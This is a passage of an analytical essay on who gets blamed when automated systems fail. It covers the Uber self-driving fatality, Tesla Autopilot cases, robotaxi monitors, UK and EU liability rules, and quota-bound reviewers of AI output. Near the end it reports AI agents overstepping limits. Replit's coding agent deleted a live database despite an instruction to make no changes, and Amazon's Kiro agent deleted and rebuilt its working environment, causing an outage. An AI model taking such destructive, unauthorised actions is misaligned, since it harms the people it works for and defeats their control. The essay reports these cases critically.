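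Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software did nothing for one second and gave the driver no warning. If firm braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Hard braking would still have softened the impact, but the design left that to the driver.

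The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, also found that the car avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

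Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip.

The safety driver had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. When she began training, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. In autumn 2017 the company replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. She no longer had a colleague beside her who might have told her to put the phone away.

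Uber could also have watched its drivers on the cameras it had installed, but it rarely did. Through occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, usually after a report of misconduct, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

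### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The last contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

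The order is hard to reconcile with the board's own description of Vasquez's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the lapse was typical, a company that relied on one driver should have expected it. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash had been predictable except for its exact time and place. He accused Vasquez of complacency, and Uber too, because it had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

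The board could have ranked the causes differently. Two months earlier, its report on a Tesla that hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, had included Autopilot's design in the probable cause because the design let the driver stop paying attention. Uber's car had also let Vasquez look away for 26.5 seconds. Unlike the Tesla driver, Vasquez was employed to look for the software's mistakes, which may explain why the board held her to a higher standard.

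None of the NTSB's six recommendations concerned the conduct of individual drivers. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state licensing authorities and one to Uber. Before the report came out, Uber had gone back to two people per car, installed cameras that sent an alert when a driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. The city put rocks in place of a decorative brick path on the central reservation that had looked as if it was meant for crossing.

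### One prosecution

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, an Arizona county attorney handling the case, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and advised the police to investigate Vasquez further (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Almost three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. The court left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor telling the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer asked for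 six months' unsupervised probation and argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

The prosecutor was wrong to say that Vasquez had one job, since Uber had merged two jobs into one. But the tablet did not distract her that night. Its records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes before the crash, although she told investigators that she had been using it just before.

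### How much blame Vasquez deserved

There is a strong case that Vasquez could have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. Even later braking might have been enough, because in Volvo's simulations the automatic brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before impact and usually slowed the car enough for Herzberg to get across. Investigators who visited at the same hour found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well, although footage from the car's cameras made the street look very dark.

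Uber had also taught her about jaywalkers, the limits of the software and the ban on phones. Streaming a programme for a whole trip is a choice, unlike losing concentration after an hour of uneventful driving, which is an honest lapse.

Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read messages in a program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse. The camera did not show the phone in the console, so the NTSB inferred what she was looking at from her gaze and the streaming records. If she was reading work messages, Uber's share of the blame would be larger. No jury tested the claim because she pleaded guilty.

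The best argument in her favour is that Uber caught 18 other drivers using their phones. If rare checks found that many, others were probably doing it too, and a version of the substitution test that asks what her colleagues *would* have done might partly excuse her. If a supervisor had watched her recordings a month earlier, she would have faced retraining or dismissal, as those drivers did; the same conduct led to a criminal case only because someone died.

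Probation for endangerment still seems a fitting penalty for ignoring the road so often in a car that could kill someone. If so, the sentence did not make Vasquez a scapegoat, though a homicide conviction might have. A better complaint is that Uber's managers were held accountable for so little. They had decided to use one driver, disable a working safety system and leave the recordings unwatched, and they had months to reconsider. Elish's moral crumple zone fits the managers' lack of accountability well but Vasquez's own conduct less well, because she had more control than the theory allows for.

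### Tesla drivers and the criminal courts

On 29 December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that this appeared to be the first American felony charge over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partly automated system.

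Aziz Riad pleaded no contest. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in 2023 a judge gave him probation, with conditions that included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service (The Truth About Cars, *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*). The widow of one victim blamed both Riad and Tesla, and told reporters that probation was too lenient (Carrier Management, 2023).

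Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. Six months after the sentence, the company recalled more than two million vehicles to fix what Fortune (2023) called a defective system for making sure that drivers using Autopilot pay attention. The law thus punished the driver for inattention, while the company that sold an inadequate safeguard against it only had to update its software. The recall does not excuse the driver for going through a red light at 74 mph without braking.

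### A jury divides the blame

Civil juries can divide responsibility in a way that criminal courts cannot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

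In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, which left most of the responsibility with McGee. The award against the company was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had argued that McGee was solely at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

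The jurors evidently thought that a manufacturer can deserve severe punishment even when the driver is mostly to blame. They were harder on the company than the participants in Avery's driving experiments were, perhaps because they heard weeks of evidence about how Tesla had designed and advertised Autopilot. One verdict can't show how juries generally behave, and Electrek (2026) counts dozens of similar cases still in the courts. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in this case, but companies settle many such claims, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a fair sample.

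In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that July when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting the company. The Chamber objects to a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

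The foundation's argument confuses a company's share of the responsibility for a crash with how badly it behaved. A driver's lapse can cause a disaster without being wicked, and the same distinction applies to companies. The court can fairly ask whether Tesla behaved badly enough to justify a $200 million penalty. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the verdict thrown out or the punitive part limited to three times the compensation. On the figures above, that limit would be about $128 million.

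### A driver who blamed the car

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, and into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that the car had been driving itself. Within four days Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

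The sheriff's office arrested Butler for manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published anything, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) largely confirmed Tesla's account. Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but the car's data indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

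A driver can also scapegoat a machine, and Tesla was probably not shifting the blame for this crash. However, the NTSB has not said why Butler pressed the accelerator, and its preliminary report named no probable cause. People sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake, especially when startled, and that would be very different from deliberate speeding.

Avila's family sued both Butler and Tesla. Their lawyer complained that Tesla was quoting crash data the family had not seen, according to KSYL's *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). The complaint is reasonable even if the data are accurate. In the Horizon scandal, the organizations that held the computer records were wrong for years, and sub-postmasters could not prove it. An independent investigator with access to the records protects both drivers and manufacturers from false claims about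 what caused a crash.

A single crash is also a poor guide to the system as a whole. Newsday reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has opened 46 special investigations over the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's automated features. It is also examining whether Full Self-Driving fails to warn drivers in fog and other poor visibility, which would give those drivers a much better complaint than Butler's and could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

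### Robotaxi monitors and remote staff

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. These monitors could tell the car to stop, but they had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them. Tesla began running some cars without monitors in January 2026.

A monitor in the passenger seat has less control than Vasquez had and should get less blame for the same inattention. But a stop button alone might make a monitor look responsible, because participants in the blame experiments gave so much weight to the formal power to intervene.

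Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, carries passengers with no employee in the car. Its software can send a question to a remote worker when it cannot interpret a scene, and the worker gives advice but does not steer. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at a time, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. Some of these workers are in the Philippines.

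Remote workers can still make the last mistake before an incident. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin prompted a remote worker to say whether a school bus ahead had its stop signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Waymo had recalled its software the month before because its cars were illegally passing school buses. An investigator could list the worker's answer as the first cause, or the company's decision to let one remote worker's quick answer settle the question.

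There seems to be no public record of a robotaxi monitor or remote worker being prosecuted. This is weak evidence that they are safe from blame, because the services are new and few of their crashes have been fatal.

The most serious robotaxi scandal so far involved a car with no operator inside to blame. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not properly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company's chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

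Blame reached much more senior people at Cruise than at Uber, which fits the suspicion that institutions pursue managers mainly when there is no operator to blame. But Cruise's leaders lost their jobs largely over what the company told regulators after the crash, and a safety driver in the car would not have excused that.

### Laws that move liability to the company

Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send notice of a violation to the manufacturer. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, even if the owner is a company.

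Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A company that withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false information commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured. Senior managers can also be liable.

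Victims have a separate route to compensation. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A family does not first have to prove that the person in the driving seat did anything wrong.

A car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take over within a set time. Once that time runs out, the user-in-charge loses immunity and is responsible for the driving again. This rule could recreate the crumple zone that Elish found in the rules for autopilots. How fair the law is will depend on how much time regulators require and how hard the warning is to miss. The government does not expect the full scheme to be in force until the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge it by its results.

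Since 2021, Germany has required cars without drivers to have a human "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. This gives the public somebody to turn to when a car is stuck, but a prosecutor could also blame this named person for a decision made with a few camera images and little time.

The British Act would not have helped Vasquez or the Tesla drivers. It treats a car as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it in order to take over immediately. The Law Commissions, which designed the scheme, drew the line there partly because people are so bad at passive monitoring. As a result, the law protects people who are free to look away but leaves full responsibility with those who have to keep watching, even though people often fail at that task.

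A manufacturer could exploit this by selling a very capable system and insisting that the customer supervise it. The Act limits this by making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself. However, it does not address manufacturers who truthfully warn drivers to supervise the system, even though most drivers will stop heeding the warning after a few hundred uneventful miles.

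## Staff who oversee AI systems

Most people who oversee AI systems do it at a desk. A radiologist looks at a brain scan on which software has marked a possible bleed. A benefits officer confirms or rejects a recommendation to stop somebody's payments. A software engineer approves changes to a live service before a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code by itself) makes them. An editor checks an article that a chatbot drafted. These overseers differ a good deal in what they can do about a mistake. The radiologist could read the scan without the software, whereas the engineer may be approving more code than anyone has time to read.

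*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects the software's report on one patient works in real time. A designer may watch for a gradual loss of accuracy over many patients and retrain the system, and a compliance officer enforces the rules on its use. Any of them can fail, but after a patient comes to harm, the radiologist's name is the one on that patient's report. The designer's failure is harder to trace from a single file because it affected every patient a little.

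### What European law requires

Data protection law created many of these jobs in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that seriously affect people if a computer alone makes them. An organization can avoid the restriction by having a person make the final decision. Regulators' guidance accepts this only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result, so an official who simply approves whatever the computer produces does not count.

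The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

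Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

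Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment did not change the wording on competent overseers.

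The two articles don't cover what happens to an overseer who misses an error. The Act's fines for breaching these duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, fall on providers and deployers. An overseer would be a deployer only in unusual cases, such as a doctor who runs a practice alone. Other overseers' liability depends on national criminal, employment and professional law. A hospital that gives the task to an untrained person breaches Article 26, but the Act gives that person no defence against a prosecutor or a licensing board. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but it has no equivalent of the aviation rule that protects staff who report their own mistakes.

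Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides the responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but awareness is a weak remedy. A radiologist who has attended a talk on over-reliance still has the same number of scans to read. After a mistake, the attendance record could count against the radiologist, much as Uber's training weakened Rafaela Vasquez's excuse.

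The strictest rule applies to identifying people from a distance, for example by face recognition. With some exceptions, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the system's logs must record who they were. A second check should catch more errors, but an investigator could find both names in the logs within minutes. The logs need not name the manager who decided how many matches the checkers had to review each hour.

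### Three hundred missed errors a year

An invented example shows why even a good reviewer will miss many errors. An insurer's AI recommends whether to pay for treatments, and a reviewer approves or rejects 400 recommendations a day, which allows 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The AI gets 1% of them wrong, or four a day. The reviewer catches 70% of these errors and so misses an average of 1.2 a day, or 300 in a working year of 250 days.

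Suppose a reviewer catches 700 of an AI system's errors in a year and misses 300. One of the missed errors denies a patient a drug, and the patient dies. The file shows that the reviewer had the contrary evidence on the screen and approved the refusal after 50 seconds, which looks careless to anyone who knows that the patient died. The file omits the 700 errors the reviewer caught and the other 299 missed errors, which did less harm and attracted no attention.

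| Arrangement | AI errors a year | Missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,000 | 300 |
| The reviewer catches 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| A second reviewer, also catching 70%, checks everything independently | 1,000 | 90 |
| The AI errs in 0.1% of cases and the reviewer still catches 70% | 100 | 30 |
| The AI errs in 0.1% of cases and the reviewer catches only 40% | 100 | 60 |

The reviewer would have to catch 99.9% of errors to miss only one a year under the original arrangement. The figure for two reviewers is optimistic, because two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things and may each rely on the other. The last row allows for automation complacency. The insurer would still have good reason to buy the better AI, which cuts missed errors by four-fifths, but the reviewer would then miss most of the AI's errors and look worse than before.

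The substitution test should clear a reviewer who misses no more errors than colleagues do. To apply it, the insurer has to measure how much the colleagues miss, which it can do by adding known errors to everyone's queue. A reviewer who catches 30% when the others catch 70% may be partly to blame. Otherwise the main responsibility lies with whoever set the quota. This latent condition can be recognised without hindsight, because the insurer's managers could have worked out the number of missed errors in advance with simple arithmetic.

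### Ben Green's criticism of oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two faults. People mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable, since an agency or its supplier can say that a human made the decision.

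Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do it. Kroll and colleagues think many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and customers. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said too many people treat a human check as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI.

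None of this justifies removing the human check. The reviewer in the example stops 700 errors a year, all of which would get through if the insurer dismissed the reviewer. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. The agency would therefore have to put a measured catch rate on record before anything went wrong, which would make it much harder to present a missed error afterwards as one employee's lapse.

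### The record so far

Few cases are public, and they are not a representative sample, because the news covers only cases that involve a striking error or a well-known company.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled the list with an AI chatbot for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. Buscaglia told the news site 404 Media that he normally checked such material but had not this time, and he took all the blame. King Features stopped working with him for breaking its AI policy. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement. News coverage hardly mentioned the chatbot's maker.

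Buscaglia could have found the invented titles with a few searches, so losing the work was not an excessive penalty. But his failure to check was not unusual. In a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans, reported in Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026), 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Nobody at King Features or the newspapers noticed the errors either, and the Sun-Times had lost a fifth of its staff to buyouts two months earlier. Printing pages that no editor has checked is a management decision, but no manager is known to have lost a job over it.

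American courts have punished lawyers for much the same thing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases. In 2023 a judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, mainly because the lawyers had kept defending the decisions after the court questioned them. LoDuca had contributed little except his signature, but by signing he promised the court that somebody had checked. Lawyers also have the time and authority to look up a case, unlike a reviewer with 72 seconds.

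In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, apologised publicly and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin received little blame for trusting the agent.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to part of the company's cloud service the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence. It said the interruption had affected one service in one region.

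Amazon employed the engineers and supplied the agent, so it had an obvious interest in blaming "user error". That explanation may still be partly right, because an ordinary script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But "user error" is an odd name for a permission that the company's own systems allowed. Amazon seems to have seen the problem as more than a single engineer's mistake, since it began requiring a second person's review before anyone could get access to live systems. It did not name the engineers, and there seems to be no public record of anyone being disciplined.

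Sometimes the organization bears the cost of an error instead of an individual employee. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report it had used an AI model to prepare. An academic had found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in the report. The government's contract was with the firm, so it had no reason to look for the employee who should have checked the footnotes.

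In the most serious case, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab early in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The American military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article of November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

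Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. Human approval is an important safeguard if the person had time to check the target, but it would also make an analyst or officer the natural first person to blame. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the average can't be used to tell how long anyone spent on the school. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside can say whether the failure lay mainly with the person who approved the target, the people who should have updated the intelligence, or the commanders who set the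 pace.

Buscaglia, Schwartz and LoDuca, the people known to have been penalized in these cases, could all have easily checked the AI's work. There seems to be no public case of a court punishing a reviewer who missed one error among thousands. Such punishments may be rare, or employers may handle these cases privately, as they do most dismissals.

### Whom workers and managers say they would blame

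Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports survey results that are fairly encouraging for frontline staff. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in industries such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. The workers read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. In one version a person had written the procedure, in another an AI had drafted it and somebody had reviewed it, and in a third nobody had reviewed the AI's draft. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed the company's leaders, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document.

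With a review, the combined share for leaders and the safety department fell from 56% to 39%. The share was 49% for the procedure that a person had written. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 17-point fall is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 56% and 49% could be. Tilo does not report who got the blame instead. It may well have been the reviewer, in which case adding a review protects a company's managers as well as its workers from blame.

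Leaders and staff also disagreed about whether their companies had AI-drafted safety documents independently reviewed. Among leaders, 74% said they did, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. TRADESAFE's vice president suggested that leaders may believe in checks that workers do not see. That could explain the frontline workers' answers, but the safety professionals' answers are harder to explain this way because they would be expected to do the checking.

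Other surveys point to different culprits, largely because their questions and respondents differ. The software company Asana asked workers who should be accountable when an AI agent fails, according to Startups Magazine. Of those surveyed, 20% named the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said that nobody was accountable or that they did not know. The two surveys need not conflict, because an end user who gives an agent a task has more control over it than a worker who merely handles a document.

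Many technology executives think they will be blamed for the errors of AI systems. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports a survey by the communications company 8x8 in which 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for agents' errors, even when somebody else controlled the agent. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) describes an IBM study of 2,000 senior technology executives, in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that heads of security could also be blamed when it is unclear who is responsible for AI risk.

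These executives describe their situation much as nurses describe an understaffed ward, but they have more options. A chief information officer can usually delay a project or argue for a larger budget, and can put an objection in writing to people who have to read it. "Accountable" may also mean only that AI is part of the job description. The surveys covered who answers for errors but did not record whether anyone had lost a job.

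In many companies, nobody is clearly responsible for overseeing AI. In a survey of 514 heads of security, between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for governing AI (Hinton 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*). Managers in a Wharton study also thought it unclear who should be responsible when AI fails (Bramwell 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*). Health care leaders were divided on the same question in a December survey by the software company ABBYY (Pennic 2026, *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible*). Most of these surveys come from companies that sell software, advice or equipment, which benefit if customers worry that nobody is in charge of AI.

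### The case for naming a responsible person

The best argument for naming somebody in advance is that people check less carefully when they think the AI is responsible. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and found that 23% worked in organizations that list AI agents on their organization or workflow charts. They then asked managers to check five documents with built-in errors, telling some that an AI tool had produced them, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

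The label made no reliable difference overall, but it did among managers whose employers already put AI agents on their organization charts. In this group, those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI than those who thought they were checking a tool's work. They also caught 7 percentage points fewer of the errors (a relative drop of about 16%) and more often asked for someone else to review the work. These managers made up less than a quarter of the sample, and the researchers divided them among three versions, so the result needs repeating.

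By these figures, even the managers checking a tool's work caught only about 44% of the errors. In the invented example, a reviewer with that catch rate would miss 560 errors a year instead of 300.

Wiles and colleagues asked managers in interviews whose fault it was if the AI made a mistake. One answered, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* mentions another participant, whose colleagues would say "Kevin made a mistake" about an AI system named Kevin. Blaming the AI is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, but it may not last beyond the first serious accident, because employers cannot fine an AI system and courts cannot jail one. Wiles and colleagues call the difference between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible an "accountability wedge". A manager who felt little responsibility while approving an AI system's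 work could be held mostly responsible after an accident.

They propose pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and setting standards for reviewing it. Wiles said in Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that if the agent does something wrong, its owner is "the one who's held responsible for it". Matthew Kropp, another of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that some human has to be responsible because software cannot be hired or fired.

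Naming a person to be held responsible for an AI agent should make people check more carefully. But it is a dangerous way to decide whom to punish, because naming someone doesn't give them more time or better information. A company could name the most junior person who touches the agent and consider the matter settled. Whether the arrangement is fair depends largely on what "held responsible" means. In many jobs it is reasonable to have to explain an error and correct it, but it is unreasonable to lose the job over an error that any colleague would have missed.

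Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a better basis for choosing the person. In one of their examples, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Having the leader approve every message would defeat the agent's purpose, and periodic reviews of its overall behaviour would come too late to prevent some harms. Baum and colleagues propose that the leader set the agent's rules beforehand, including when it must stop and ask, then inspect its records and revise the rules.

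In return, the leader must answer for what the agent does even without being at fault. Baum and colleagues justify this strict duty on the grounds that the leader could have taken precautions earlier. They accept that luck still matters, since two people who set equally good rules may have to answer for very different results. The justification works well for somebody who chose the agent and its limits, but not for a reviewer who joined later and had no say in either. A company that wants to name one person fairly should therefore choose someone more senior than the reviewer.

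### What makes an overseer easy to blame

Overseers are most likely to become scapegoats when they must sign off on an AI system's output but have little authority, time or information. Signing off turns a weak check into a formal decision, and an "approve" button gives them the sort of formal power that counted heavily against drivers in the experiments.

Staff can lack the authority to overrule an AI system in practice even when the rules grant it. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth expected its case managers to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target could be disciplined. The company said the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage. Patients' families sued the company, not the case managers. But if a case manager had approved an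 early discharge that led to a death, the discharge would have been recorded as a human decision.

Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an organization that has to explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence to reconstruct it, and an individual reviewer usually has less evidence. To avoid ending up in the position of the sub-postmasters in the Horizon scandal, overseers need a right to see the logs of the cases they are accused of mishandling, and an independent expert to interpret them.

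Several proposals would have employers write down who does what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting how an organization oversees a system, including how much time is available and how responsibilities are divided. Kroll and colleagues recommend making requirements and responsibilities traceable. Such records could protect a reviewer, but only if they cover managers too. If a log included the reviewer's 50 seconds but not the meeting where the quota was set, it would be lopsided in the same way as the Columbia investigators' evidence.

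Lack of time is the easiest of these weaknesses to measure and probably the most expensive to fix. An employer can test its reviewers with known errors, measure how the catch rate changes as the daily quota rises, and set the quota accordingly. Halving the reviewer's 400 decisions would mean hiring a second reviewer, a kind of remedy that hospitals' own investigation teams rarely recommended. Managers should use the test results mainly to assess the team. If they use them mainly to rank individuals, reviewers will learn to spot the planted errors and reject anything that resembles them.

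Reviewers must also be able to report errors safely, including their own. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by the AI company Writer in which 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. A just-culture policy could help the employer learn about the other 299 errors before one killed somebody, though it would not bind a prosecutor.
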